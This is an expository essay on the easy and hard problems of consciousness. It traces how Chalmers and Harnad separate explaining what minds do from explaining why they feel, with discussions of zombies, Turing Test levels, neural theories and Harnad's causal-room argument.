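# Chalmers and Harnad on the Easy and Hard Problems: Explaining What Minds Do and Explaining Why They Feel

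## Two questions about the mind and where the labels came from

The easy and hard problems of consciousness are two tasks in explaining the mind. The easy problems, which are easy only by comparison, are to explain what minds do, including how people and animals perceive, remember, report and act. The hard problem is to explain experience, or why any of this activity feels like something to the creature doing it. The philosopher David Chalmers popularized the two labels in the mid-1990s. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who works on language, meaning and computation, has since applied them to cognitive science as a whole, using "doing" for the easy side and "feeling" for the hard side.

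Both problems arise when someone touches a hot stove. The burn hurts, and the heat also sets off a chain of causes and effects, every step of which physiologists and psychologists can study. Nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and send signals to the spinal cord, which makes the arm muscles contract and pull the hand away. Signals also reach the brain, and the person looks at the hand, swears, holds it under cold water, favours the other hand for a few days and is more careful around stoves afterwards.

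The word "consciousness" covers both parts of the story. A bystander who says the person was conscious of the burn may mean that the person noticed it, could say where it was and acted on it, and may also mean that it hurt. People don't have to choose between these meanings in conversation, because noticing a burn and being in pain normally happen together. But anyone proposing a theory of consciousness has to specify which one it explains, since a full account of how the brain registers and reports a burn might not explain why it is painful. Harnad (1995), in *Why and How We Are Not Zombies*, advised readers to skip the details about "self-awareness" and ask only whether there is "something hurting when pinched".

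### What it is like, and the explanatory gap

Philosophers usually refer to the painful part of the story with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". The phrase is easy to misread, so he explained in a footnote that it means how things are for the one who has the experience, not what the experience resembles.

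Most bats find their way by sonar. They give out rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains work out the distance, size, shape and motion of objects from the echoes. Zoologists can learn all of this. Nagel took it for granted that bats have experience, and argued that we can still form only a sketchy idea of what it is like. Imagining hanging upside down in an attic all day does not help, because it shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

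Nagel brought in the bat to make a point about explanation. Some theories analyse the mind entirely in terms of functional states, which are defined by what causes them and what they cause. Nagel argued that such an analysis leaves out experience, because it could also apply to robots that behaved like people "though they experienced nothing". He allowed that perhaps no such robot could exist, because anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. But if so, he thought, nobody would discover it merely by analysing the concept of experience. He did not deny that conscious states cause behaviour, but he thought an account of their causes and effects was not a complete account of them.

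Joseph Levine named this difficulty the "explanatory gap". In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that stands in philosophers' examples for whatever bodily state turns out to go with pain. The statement about heat leaves out nothing important. Heat makes mercury expand and some gases rise, and physics shows how moving molecules could do these things. The statement about pain accounts for what pain does. Damage to the skin excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off avoidance, and this is very nearly the stove story. But the statement does not explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about the firing of C-fibres makes it fit that feeling better than some other.

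Levine took seriously the reply that the link between nerve activity and feeling is a brute fact, like the strength of gravity, which physicists do not derive from anything deeper. But he thought a brute fact would be odd here, because consciousness occurs only in highly organized physical systems, and a materialist expects what happens at that level to be explainable by what happens at the levels below. The philosopher Saul Kripke had used similar intuitions to argue that statements such as "pain is the firing of C-fibres" are false. Levine concluded only that such statements leave something unexplained, and held that they and materialism may still be true.

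Harnad's account of pain in *No Easy Way Out* (2001) is much like Levine's, but it leads to a slightly different question. On his account, pain signals tissue injury, and the machinery behind it makes an animal protect the damaged part and avoid whatever did the damage. Scientists could describe and test all of that machinery and still not know why pain feels like something. Harnad asks why pain feels like anything at all, whereas Levine mostly asks why it feels this way and not another way. An answer to Levine's question would not automatically answer Harnad's.

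### Whether something feels, and why it feels

Harnad (2012) writes in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* that other people can observe someone's behaviour and brain activity, but only the person who has a feeling can observe it. When someone is burned on a stove, everyone else has to infer that they feel pain. Philosophers call this the other-minds problem.

The inference causes no trouble between neighbours. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), replying to a critic of thinking machines, called the normal practice a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Doubt grows as the creature in question becomes less like us. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, grants that his neighbour has a mind and asks where real uncertainty begins on the way from other mammals to invertebrates, micro-organisms, plants and artefacts. The problem also arises in medicine. During some epileptic seizures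 patients keep moving automatically, and a neurologist cannot be sure whether they feel anything, because they cannot speak at the time and remember nothing later.

Other sciences worry less about unobservable things, and in 1995 Harnad used quarks to explain why. Physicists could accept quarks that no one would ever see if a theory with quarks predicted observations that a theory without them did not. Harnad argued that supposing a creature feels adds no prediction about what it will do. His argument assumes that feeling has no effect of its own on behaviour, which is one of the most disputed claims in the subject.

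The other-minds problem is how to tell whether something feels, while the hard problem is how to explain how and why it does. Someone with a burnt hand has no doubt that it hurts, but is no nearer to knowing why activity in nerves should hurt. The two problems are easy to confuse because both are about feeling and neither can be solved by the usual methods. Harnad himself once called the other-minds problem "the flip side" of the mind-body problem.

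Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that knowing whether something feels would not explain how or why it feels. If an all-knowing deity told us that a certain robot, able to do everything a human being can do, does feel, that would settle the other-minds problem for that robot, but we would still not know how or why it feels. A longer version of the argument, from 1995, starts with any anatomical, chemical or functional property that we might guess separates conscious things from unconscious ones. Checking the guess would run into the other-minds problem. Even if the guess were right, we could ask what a thing with the property would lack if it were not conscious. If the only answer is "consciousness", we can still ask why it could not have the property without consciousness, and Harnad wrote that nobody has the faintest idea what a satisfactory reply would look like.

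Knowing that a robot feels would not explain why it feels, so the two questions are clearly independent in that direction. But knowing why certain processes are felt would give us something to look for in robots and bats. Levine connected the two problems in this way. Suppose aliens show every sign of pain but have a hydraulic nervous system, with valves opening where our C-fibres would fire. As long as nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing hurts, we can't tell whether a valve's opening would hurt too.

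### Zombies and levels of the Turing Test

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that does everything a conscious being does but has no experience. It would snatch its hand from a hot stove, swear, and complain of pain without feeling any.

Authors differ over how closely the zombie must match us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) defines zombies as exactly like us in all physical respects. Few philosophers, if any, believe that such beings exist, but they argue over whether zombies are possible, because if they are, it seems that physicalism (the view that everything is physical) must be false. Harnad's zombie only has to behave like us. Nobody could tell it from one of us by anything it did over a lifetime, but it might have come from another planet or a laboratory and have quite different insides. Harnad also doesn't rely on the claim that zombies are possible.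 In 1995 he suspected that anything able to do all that we can do would be conscious. He uses the zombie to ask how and why we are not zombies ourselves.

Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If the judge cannot tell, Turing saw no good reason to say that one thinks and the other does not. Harnad turned this test into a scale to specify exactly how much a candidate must be able to do.

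T2 is the test in Turing's form, with words in and words out. Harnad calls it the pen-pal version. Fooling a panel of judges for an evening proves nothing, he says, because the candidate must be able to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime. T3 adds a body, so the candidate is a robot that must also see, handle and move among things in the world as a person does, again for a lifetime. Harnad doubts that verbal ability could exist entirely without the senses, since someone could enclose a blue object with a letter and ask the pen-pal its colour, and a computer with no senses would be unable to answer. T4 adds the insides, so the candidate's brain must also work as ours does, down to fine detail. The border between T3 and T4 is blurred in places. Blushing, for example, is a process inside the body that other people can see, and Harnad counts it under T3.

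Harnad's further level, T5, is for a candidate physically identical to us down to the molecules. A zombie as the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it would pass T5, while the zombie in Harnad's 1995 paper has to pass only T3. Passing at any level shows what the candidate can do, but still leaves the other-minds problem of whether it feels and the hard problem of why it should.

### How the labels arose

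Turing had already responded to the objection that his test leaves feeling out. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, if this standard were taken to the extreme, each of us could be certain only of our own mind. He added that he did not mean to suggest there was "no mystery about consciousness", but he doubted that anyone had to solve such mysteries before answering the question about machines.

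Harnad's view of this passage has become more favorable over the years. In 2001 he complained that Turing had brought up the other-minds problem only to dismiss it. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), he wrote more neutrally that Turing "brackets" the capacity to feel. In *Doing and Feeling* (2025), he wrote that Turing had "clearly recognized" that explaining performance does not explain feeling at all. The 1950 text best supports the 2019 reading, because Turing put consciousness to one side but did not say that an explanation of performance could never explain it.

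Chalmers and Harnad were in contact before either had published on a "hard problem". In 1992 Chalmers, then a graduate student, took part in an e-mail discussion about computation that Harnad had organized. According to Horgan's *How Dave Chalmers Invented the “Hard Problem”*, Chalmers had begun in the early 1990s to separate consciousness from functions such as perception and self-monitoring, which he called "the straightforward stuff". At some point he found it useful to call consciousness hard and the functions easy.

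In 1995 Chalmers and Harnad both published papers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Harnad's was a short piece on zombies that he had presented that February at a press conference at the Royal Society in London. It discusses the other-minds problem and the mind-body problem at some length but never mentions an easy problem or a hard one. Chalmers's paper, *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, spread the labels and drew 26 commentaries. In his 1997 reply, *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers played down his own part. He wrote that the formulation had caught on because "everyone knew what the hard problem was all along". He claimed credit for "a catchy name", a small restatement of points that philosophers already knew, and a particular approach to them.

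Harnad first clearly used both labels in *The Hardships of Cognitive Science* (1998), his review of the book that collected this exchange. He agreed with Chalmers ("Chalmers is right") that the hard problem is to explain why and how it feels like something to be conscious. If we were zombies, he wrote, only the easy problems would remain, which he described as reverse-engineering our capacity for "thought, word and deed". He therefore adopted the labels between 1995 and 1998, although he kept some distance from them for a while. In 2001 he still told general readers that it had "lately become fashionable" in cognitive science to talk this way.

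By 2012 Harnad no longer kept his distance from Chalmers's terms. The abstract of his *Alan Turing and the “hard” and “easy” problem of cognition* (2012) opens by presenting the easy and hard problems as the problems of cognitive science. Chalmers had listed several easy problems, each about explaining a function connected with consciousness, whereas Harnad now had a single easy problem that covered everything we are able to do.

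## Chalmers's easy problems and the hard problem of experience

Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, listed seven easy problems. Each concerns something people sometimes mean by "conscious". For example, we call a person conscious when they are awake and an action conscious when it is deliberate. Chalmers also described what an explanation would have to supply for most of these problems. He did not do this for discrimination or attention, but the same approach extends to them easily.

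- The ability to discriminate, categorize and react to stimuli: how a system tells one stimulus from another, sorts it with others of its kind and responds accordingly.
- The integration of information: which mechanisms bring separate pieces of information together so that later processes can use them.
- The reportability of mental states: how a system produces reports, such as "my hand hurts", on what is going on inside it.
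- Access to one's own internal states: how those states affect the system, and how it uses information about them to direct what it does next.
- The focus of attention: how a system picks out some of the information reaching it and processes that more fully than the rest.
- The deliberate control of behaviour: how central processes use the information they have gathered to guide action.
- The difference between wakefulness and sleep: which processes in the nervous system make an animal respond to its surroundings when awake and largely ignore them when asleep.

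Chalmers called these problems easy because researchers know what kind of explanation to look for. They need to find a neural or computational mechanism that does the job in question. He guessed that getting the details right would still take "a century or two of difficult empirical work". The philosopher Patricia Churchland objected that we understand little about how the brain combines the senses to guide movement. Chalmers agreed, but replied that we know what we need to find out, which is how information from different sensory areas comes together and helps control action. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) describes the easy problems as "puzzles rather than mysteries".

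All seven problems are about functions. Chalmers used the word for any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not the role has a purpose or the system was designed to play it. A phobia that makes someone run out of a room has a function in this sense, even if it does the person no good.

The philosopher E. J. Lowe objected that nothing can truly report or discriminate unless it can think, and that thinking requires consciousness. If so, nobody could explain reports without explaining consciousness too. Chalmers thought this was mostly a disagreement about words. If a zombie's "it hurts" is not a real report, we can call it a "pseudo-report", and the easy problem is then to explain pseudo-reports. He added that if he were writing the list of easy problems again, he would make clear that only the functioning matters. Attention and memory need the same care, because they have an experiential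 side as well as a functional one. When someone strains to hear a faint sound, for example, the list includes how the brain selects and amplifies the signal, but not the experience of hearing it.

The hard problem is to explain experience, which for Chalmers includes the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs, pains, orgasms, mental images, emotions and the stream of conscious thought. In 2002 he added the experience of thinking that one is late. Because "consciousness" is ambiguous, he preferred to reserve the word for experience and call the functions "awareness". He complained that papers on consciousness often open with the mystery of subjective experience, then present a theory of something like reportability, and end with the claim that consciousness is tractable after all.

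### The argument about functions

Chalmers's reason for putting experience in a separate category has to do with how we explain functions. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We can define each item on the list by a function. For a mental state to be reportable, for example, is just for the system to be able to produce verbal reports of it.
2. To explain how a system performs a function, we specify a mechanism that performs it.
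3. Neural or computational mechanisms can therefore explain everything on the list.
4. Once we have explained all these functions, we can still sensibly ask why experience accompanies them.
5. No such question remains once we have explained how genes or learning work.
6. Explaining the functions is therefore not enough to explain experience.

A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it from one generation to the next. Biologists found that DNA does this. Someone who accepted their account, but complained that they had not explained how DNA is a gene, would have misunderstood the word "gene". Similarly, we have explained learning if we can show how information from an animal's surroundings changes what it can do. But someone who says "you have explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but not how anyone experiences it" has made no such mistake.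 Chalmers thought that life, like genes and learning, is explained once we explain what living things do. He therefore rejected the comparison between his view and vitalism, the old belief that living things need a vital spirit.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the question about experience stays open. Anyone who thinks "experience" is just the name of some function will say that this question closes in the same way as the question about genes. Chalmers admitted that his arguments took for granted that experience exists and is distinct from any function. He thought this was the natural starting point and that those who reject it have to show why. But he denied that he was arguing from ignorance. He wrote that however much neuroscientists discover about the brain's mechanisms, they will be discovering how it performs functions.

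Chalmers allowed that experience might "turn out to play an important cognitive role". For instance, people might learn to be careful around stoves because burns hurt. An account of that role would not fully explain the pain, because we could still ask why whatever plays the role should hurt. He also allowed that research on some function might produce the insight that explains experience, but he denied that anyone could pick out a function in advance and be sure that explaining it would explain experience too.

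That conclusion is fairly modest. Later in the same paper Chalmers drew a stronger one, that no purely physical account could explain experience, and in 2002 he set out the reasoning in two premises: that physical accounts explain at most structure (how things are arranged in space and time) and function, and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness. Adding the premise that whatever has no physical explanation is not physical makes this an argument against materialism. One can accept only the modest conclusion, much as Levine did with his explanatory gap. Polger (2014), in *Review of David J. Chalmers, Constructing the World*, questioned whether the influential "hard problem" is Chalmers's own, since Chalmers's version rests on particular views about explanation, reduction and the meaning of concepts.

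### Seeing a red mug and saying so

Suppose someone looks at a mug and, when a friend asks what colour it is, answers "red". Light from the mug falls on the retina, where cells sensitive to different wavelengths respond to it by different amounts. The visual system compares their responses to analyse the light along three separate axes. Signals then travel through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, described this route in macaque monkeys. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to simple features, such as an edge at a certain angle in a tiny part of the scene, while neurons in a later area called V4 respond mostly to colour and shape. People also need particular parts of the cortex to see colour. Crick and Koch (2003) noted that brain damage can take away colour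 perception while leaving most other conscious perception intact.

The brain has now discriminated this light from light of other kinds. It must also categorize the light, which means treating it like the light from tomatoes and fire engines despite differences in shade. Other processes combine the colour with the shape, so that the red belongs to the mug and not to the table. Still others make the result available to memory and speech, find the word "red" and move the lips and tongue. Scientists can't yet fill in every step, but some mechanism carries out each one. A complete account would trace the whole chain of causes that led the person to say "red" and not "green".

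The hard problem arises only once that account is complete, with no stage missing between V4 and speech. Chalmers asked why, when a visual system discriminates and categorizes, the person also has a sensation of vivid red. Nothing in the account rules out the whole process going on "in the dark", without any experience.

The philosopher Frank Jackson made a related point with an imaginary neuroscientist called Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary could describe the whole chain from the mug to the word, but it seems that she would not know what it is like to see red until she saw something red. Chalmers mentioned a real scientist in a similar position, the Norwegian sensory biologist Knut Nordby. He studied the physiology of colour vision although his own retinas had no cones, the cells that make colour vision possible.

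### Oscillations and the global workspace

Chalmers applied his argument to two scientific theories he considered representative. One came from the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They started from the fact that different parts of the brain process different features of the same thing. When we listen to a friend, some neurons respond to the movement of the face, others to its colour and others to the words, and the brain somehow has to bind these features together.

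Crick and Koch proposed that the neurons responding to one object fire in step. They called the rhythm a 40-hertz oscillation, or 40 cycles a second, though the rate could vary between 35 and 75 hertz. Their evidence came mainly from the visual cortex of cats. In one experiment, two neurons about 7 millimetres apart fired more closely in step when the cat saw a single moving bar than when it saw two shorter, separate ones. Crick and Koch also suggested that the oscillations activate working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, but they admitted having no experimental support for this.

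Chalmers argued that if the theory were right, we might understand binding, and perhaps some forms of memory. But the theory connects the oscillations with experience only through binding and storage, and it does not explain why binding or storing information should come with experience. More detail about the oscillations would not supply that explanation, and if we already had it, the detail would be "just the icing on the cake". Chalmers also suspected that the brain binds some information unconsciously, in which case binding would not be a reliable sign of experience.

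Chalmers did not think Crick and Koch were really claiming to solve the hard problem. He quoted a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed to forget about subjective feelings for the time being and study visual awareness, such as the ability to describe a cup of cappuccino and reach for it. Crick and Koch's 1990 paper only partly supports this reading. They set aside the question of whether two people see the same red, but they also wrote that only explanations at the neural level could solve the problem of consciousness in the long run, and that an adequate theory should explain how we see colour at all.

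By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that 40-hertz oscillations were sufficient for consciousness. They also said they were postponing the hard problem. They would look for the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of neural events that gives rise to some aspect of a conscious perception, and hope that explaining it would make the hard problem clearer. Their change of mind does not weaken Chalmers's criticism, because he had assumed for the sake of argument that the oscillations did everything Crick and Koch hoped.

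Chalmers's other example was a psychological theory by Bernard Baars. In *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, Baars (1997) wrote that he developed it to explain many matched pairs of conscious and unconscious processes, such as performing a skill with conscious effort at first and automatically after practice. On his theory, the mind contains many specialized unconscious processors that compete to place information in a "global workspace", which makes it available to all the others. In his 1988 book, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he compared the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station.

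If Baars is right, information about the red mug reaches the workspace, and the processors for speech, memory and movement can all use it. That could explain how someone can talk about the mug, remember it and pick it up, and Chalmers thought the theory promising as an account of awareness in his functional sense. The best explanation the theory offers for why we experience what is in the workspace is that it is globally accessible, but this leaves open why global accessibility should give rise to experience. Baars worded his central idea cautiously, writing that conscious experience is "closely associated with" a global workspace.

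In a later conversation, Baars suggested accepting the link between the workspace and experience as a brute fact. Chalmers saw some merit in this but pointed out that the theory would then need a basic principle in addition to its facts about processing. He was proposing such principles himself, which he called psychophysical laws.

Experiments on the successor to Baars's theory have not explained why brain activity comes with experience. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), including Chalmers, compared this successor, global neuronal workspace theory, with integrated information theory by recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures. The results challenged key parts of both theories. Even a clear win for the workspace theory would not have explained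 experience, because the predictions were about where and when brain activity carries information about what people see, and about which brain areas act together.

Chalmers extended his criticism to more exotic proposals, which appealed to chaos, quantum mechanics or, in the physicist Roger Penrose's case, processes that no algorithm can carry out. These ideas might help to explain how people make random choices or have mathematical insights, but they would leave open why the processes involved give rise to experience. Chalmers suspected that quantum theories of consciousness owed some of their appeal to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the idea that because consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, they may have a common source.

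### Five strategies for research

Chalmers counted the easy problems among the most interesting unsolved problems in cognitive science, and he did not want scientists to stop working on them. He wanted scientists to be explicit about what they were trying to explain, and he distinguished five strategies.

Some researchers regard experience as too difficult for now, or as outside science altogether, and instead study reportability or the concept of the self. Chalmers considered this worthwhile but relatively unambitious as research on consciousness, and he warned that readers might mistake the results for a theory of experience. Koch's plan to forget about subjective feelings and study awareness of the cappuccino is an example of this approach.

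Another strategy is to deny that anything is left to explain once the functions have been explained. Its supporters either reject experience outright or say that "experience" means something like the capacity to discriminate and report. Chalmers, who cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others, granted that this gives a simpler theory but found it unsatisfactory. He thought that experience is the central fact a theory of consciousness has to explain, and that people who deny it are "ducking the question".

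He was nearly as critical of researchers who take experience seriously and claim to have explained it fully with a functional model. He wrote that they describe a good deal of information processing and then suddenly bring in experience, passing over the crucial step so quickly that it looks "something like magic".

Chalmers saw more promise in attempts to explain the structure of experience. The colours we see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and these three dimensions correspond to the three axes along which the visual system analyses light. Facts about visual processing can therefore help explain why orange looks more like red than like blue. He called this strategy plausible but limited, because it takes the existence of experience for granted. It also cannot explain any non-structural features of experience. For example, we can imagine someone whose experiences of red and green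 are the reverse of ours, even though all the similarities and differences among colours stay the same.

The last strategy is to look for the substrate of experience, the brain processes from which it arises. Crick and Koch did this when they searched for a neural correlate. Chalmers thought the strategy reasonable, because almost everyone agrees that experience arises from brain processes in one way or another. But experimenters cannot observe experience directly, so they need careful theoretical argument to justify claiming that a given process accompanies it. He also thought that even a complete list of the processes that give rise to experience would not explain why or how they do so.

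## Harnad's easy problem of doing and hard problem of feeling

Chalmers listed seven functions, but Harnad puts everything people and animals can do under one heading, "doing." In his *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), this covers recognizing, handling and talking about objects, as well as moving around. Anyone can observe doing, with instruments if necessary. "Feeling" includes pains and moods, but Harnad thinks it also feels like something to see an apple, to pick it up, and to believe or doubt something about it. Most of what we do while awake therefore involves feeling too. A machine could recognize an apple, but when we recognize one, it also feels like something to us.

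In *Doing and Feeling*, Harnad classed a system's ability to keep track of its own states as doing. Burglar alarms and chatbots can both detect and report their internal states, but he saw only ordinary physical processes there unless it feels like something to be in those states. Chalmers similarly counted access to one's own internal states among the easy problems.

### Reverse-engineering what people can do

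We can observe what other people do but not their thinking, and people don't know how they themselves think. Harnad (2012), in *Alan Turing and the "Easy" and "Hard" Problem of Cognition*, credits Turing with a method that starts from what people do. Researchers try to design a system that can do everything a person can do, so well that nobody could tell it from a person by its performance. If they succeed, the mechanism that gives the system its abilities will count as an explanation of ours.

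Harnad calls this reverse engineering. An engineer designing a bridge or an oven knows what it should do and uses known physics to build it. Cognitive scientists start with products that evolution has already designed and have to figure out how they work. Harnad compared them to engineers whose vacuum cleaners grow on trees. Those engineers could propose a theory of how the vacuum cleaners pick up dust, build a machine based on the theory, and see whether it picks up dust too. In 2019 he gave the example of an artificial heart based on our theory of the heart. If it pumps blood, it passes what he called the "Turing Test" for cardiac function.

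The robot does not have to copy everything about us. Harnad's *On the “Easy Problem” (EP) vs. the “Hard Problem” (HP)* (2025), a reply to a student, limits the easy problem to cognitive capacities and excludes "vegetative" ones. His *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025) adds that the aim is to explain what people are capable of, without having to model a particular person's life. Harnad uses "robot" for any autonomous causal system that can do some of the things people and animals do. By this definition we are robots too, and the task of cognitive science is to find out what kind.

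Harnad wrote in 2012 that researchers were nowhere near solving the easy problem. In 2025 he said that nobody knows whether they ever will, but that there is no more reason to doubt that they will than there is for any other normal scientific problem.

### Why brain activity counts as doing

People often tell Harnad that they are not robots and want to know how their own brains work. He considers this a fair request, but thinks that meeting it takes more of the same kind of explanation. Neurons fire and chemicals pass between them, and scientists with the right instruments can record all of it, so Harnad counts these events as doings inside the body. A robot that matched both these events and our outward behaviour, which he calls a "Turing biorobot", would pass T4. He wrote in 2025 that T2, T3 and T4 together amount to "total empirical indistinguishability", because no observation could then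 distinguish the robot from a person.

In the stove example, C-fibres firing and the hand pulling away are both things the body does, so even a complete explanation of both would belong to the easy problem.

The student who wrote to Harnad in 2025 asked whether feelings might have a strictly physiological explanation. Harnad replied by imagining a discovery about as favourable to that idea as possible. Scientists find a chemical that only the brains of sentient organisms produce, and only while they are feeling something. People lose consciousness as soon as the chemical runs out, and no robot can pass T3 without it. Harnad said that this would still not explain how or why anyone feels. It would show that we need the chemical to do what we do, but not why we also need to feel.

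The example makes a good case that a perfect correlate of feeling would not by itself explain feeling, but it does not rule out that a further theory about the chemical could. To rule that out, Harnad relies on an argument about causes.

Knowledge of the brain could still help with the other-minds problem. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad considered what would follow if nothing could pass T3 for a lifetime without sharing some or all of our inner workings. We would then judge robots more as we judge other people, who resemble us inside as well as outside. How and why the robots felt would remain unexplained.

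### The argument from causal room

Harnad asks what feeling pain adds to the things most people would say we need it for, which are noticing an injury and doing something about it. A mechanism could detect the damage, pull the hand out of the fire, store a memory of what happened, avoid fires in future and say whatever needs saying, all without feeling anything.

He set out the general argument most compactly in a 2011 reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth. It has four steps.

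1. There is no evidence of a separate mental force.
2. Science can fully explain doing without mentioning feeling.
3. So no causal room is left for feeling in any explanation.
4. Yet each of us knows perfectly well that we feel.

Harnad concluded that feeling is real but seems causally superfluous, and he thinks this is what makes the hard problem hard.

The first premise is about physics, which recognizes four fundamental forces: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces. If minds could move matter by a fifth force, as believers in psychokinesis suppose, Harnad thinks the hard problem would have an easy solution. Scientists could measure what feelings do and accept the force as a basic fact, as they accept gravity. But generations of parapsychologists have looked for a fifth force without finding it. In 1995 Harnad also pointed out that such a force would put the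 law of conservation of energy in doubt.

To support the second premise, Harnad compared pulling back a burnt hand with growing wings and with the beating of the heart. Evolution favoured all three because they helped animals survive and reproduce, and nobody supposes that an animal has to feel like growing wings before it can grow them. Survival likewise depends on moving the hand, so the pain looks like an unnecessary step between the injury and the movement. Engineers can already build simple robots that withdraw a damaged limb and are about as likely to feel as a toaster.

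These cases show that some useful doing needs no feeling. The second premise extends this claim to all doing, including conversation and scientific research, which nobody can yet fully explain. It is therefore a prediction about the solution to the easy problem, though Harnad usually states it as if it were settled.

The third step is that once an explanation accounts for every cause of what we do, it leaves no room for feeling to contribute anything. In 2012 Harnad insisted that this means no room at all, "not just 'thin' room". Critics dispute this step in particular, because a process already in the explanation might itself be the feeling.

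Harnad turned to Descartes for the last premise. Someone with a toothache can doubt that the pain comes from the tooth, since it may come from the jaw. With more effort, they can doubt that they have a tooth, a mouth or a body, or that there was a yesterday. But they can't doubt that it feels the way it feels right now. Because of this certainty, Harnad can't drop feeling from what needs explaining, as a scientist might drop something else that played no part in any theory.

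When Harnad asks why we feel, he is asking what feeling does, not what purpose anyone had for it. He compares this to asking what an unfamiliar engine part does and what would go wrong without it. An engineer can eventually answer that question, but Harnad thinks feeling is the one component for which nobody has an answer. He finds this ironic because feeling seems to us to be a cause. People who burn a hand feel that they pulled it away because it hurt.

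Harnad does not conclude from this argument that feeling is non-physical. In 2011 he wrote that the brain surely causes both doing and feeling, somehow, and that the hard problem, at least for cognitive science, is one of explanation, not metaphysics. He has been less consistent about how hard the problem is. The abstract of the 2011 essay calls explaining feeling impossible, while the essay itself says "perhaps even impossible".

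### Degrees of freedom

Harnad also makes the argument in terms of testing. A theorist's degrees of freedom are the choices the evidence leaves open, so that the theorist can change something and see whether the new version does better. When there is little evidence, many theories fit it. In 1995 Harnad pointed out that there are many ways to build a machine that does one small part of what we can do, most of them probably unrelated to how we do it. The more the machine has to do, the fewer designs will work.

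Scientists hope that only the true theory will remain in the end, but there is no guarantee that it will. In his 2025 reply to the student, Harnad imagined that researchers solve the easy problem with six different designs, each of which can do everything we can do. No test of what the designs do could then show which one is right. He considers this an ordinary limit on science that physicists would also face if several complete theories of the universe fitted all the data.

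In 1995 Harnad suggested one way to narrow down the candidate designs, by looking inside them and keeping those that resemble us internally. He doubted this would be necessary, and it would only add the brain to the evidence that a design has to match. Once a design matched that evidence too, researchers would again have nothing left to test.

By then they would have explained everything observable about us, but each of us would still know that we feel. No experiment could help to explain this, because researchers would already have all the possible results. The student had asked how the easy problem could use up the degrees of freedom when nobody has solved it. Harnad answered that solving it would use them up. At present, researchers can still change their models and try again. On this view, solving the easy problem would make the hard problem harder.

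The student had also asked why we should treat these as two problems when we haven't solved either. The answer depends on what the solution looks like. If the successful design worked only because some part of it felt, and its designers could say what the feeling did, the two problems would be solved together. Harnad doesn't expect this because of the second premise of his argument about causes, so the point about degrees of freedom cannot support that premise.

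### Why feeling is not like a quark

Harnad compares feeling with quarks to show why he thinks feeling is a special case. Physicists accept quarks because including them improves the predictions of physics. A complete theory of doing would predict just as well without feeling, so scientists would leave feeling out if they judged it by the same standard.

Leaving feeling out of the theory would be a mistake, because we do feel. Harnad wrote in 1995 that the complete theory would explain all the data except the existence of consciousness, which each of us can observe in our own case, as when we have a headache. Feelings differ in this way from quarks, which are unobservable but useful for prediction. Only the person who has a feeling can observe it, and if Harnad is right, it doesn't help predict what that person will do.

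If he is wrong and a theory that includes feeling predicts our behaviour better than any theory without it, scientists could accept that other people feel for the same reason they accept that quarks exist.

### "I've lost a pound"

Someone who knows what "apple" means can point to apples, describe them and use the word in sentences that other people understand. These abilities are all doing, so they belong to the easy problem, but Harnad thinks meaning also requires feeling. In his 2011 exchanges he gave a formula in which meaning has three ingredients. The speaker must be able to recognize and handle the things the words refer to, which he calls grounding. Other people must be able to make consistent sense of what the speaker says. And it must feel like something to the speaker to mean it. A robot might have the first two ingredients without the third. Its words would then be grounded, but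 on Harnad's definition it would not mean anything by them.

Harnad's example is the sentence "I've lost a pound", which could be about money or about weight. A listener needs context to know which, but the speaker already knows. Harnad says that it feels different to say the sentence with one meaning than with the other, even though the words sound the same. He accepts that the two meanings also go with different tendencies to act. Someone who has lost a coin, for instance, may start looking for it, while someone who has lost weight will not.

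Harnad admits that most philosophers disagree, and he suggests asking a psychophysicist instead. Psychophysicists study how small a difference people can detect between two sounds or two lights. Harnad says they will tell you that people decide whether two sounds are the same by whether the sounds seem the same to them. In conversation we constantly judge whether two meanings are the same, and he would find it surprising if we felt differences between sounds but not between meanings.

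Talking would then be rather like blindsight, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage say they can't see but can still tell apart some of the things in front of them. We would hear and reply to words as if they were in a foreign language we didn't understand.

This argument from analogy has a gap. As Harnad says, psychophysicists measure what people can tell apart, which is a kind of doing. They could get the same results for sounds and for meanings even if people felt only the differences between sounds. To close the gap, he relies on our sense of what we mean, which he thinks is as sure as our sense of what we see.

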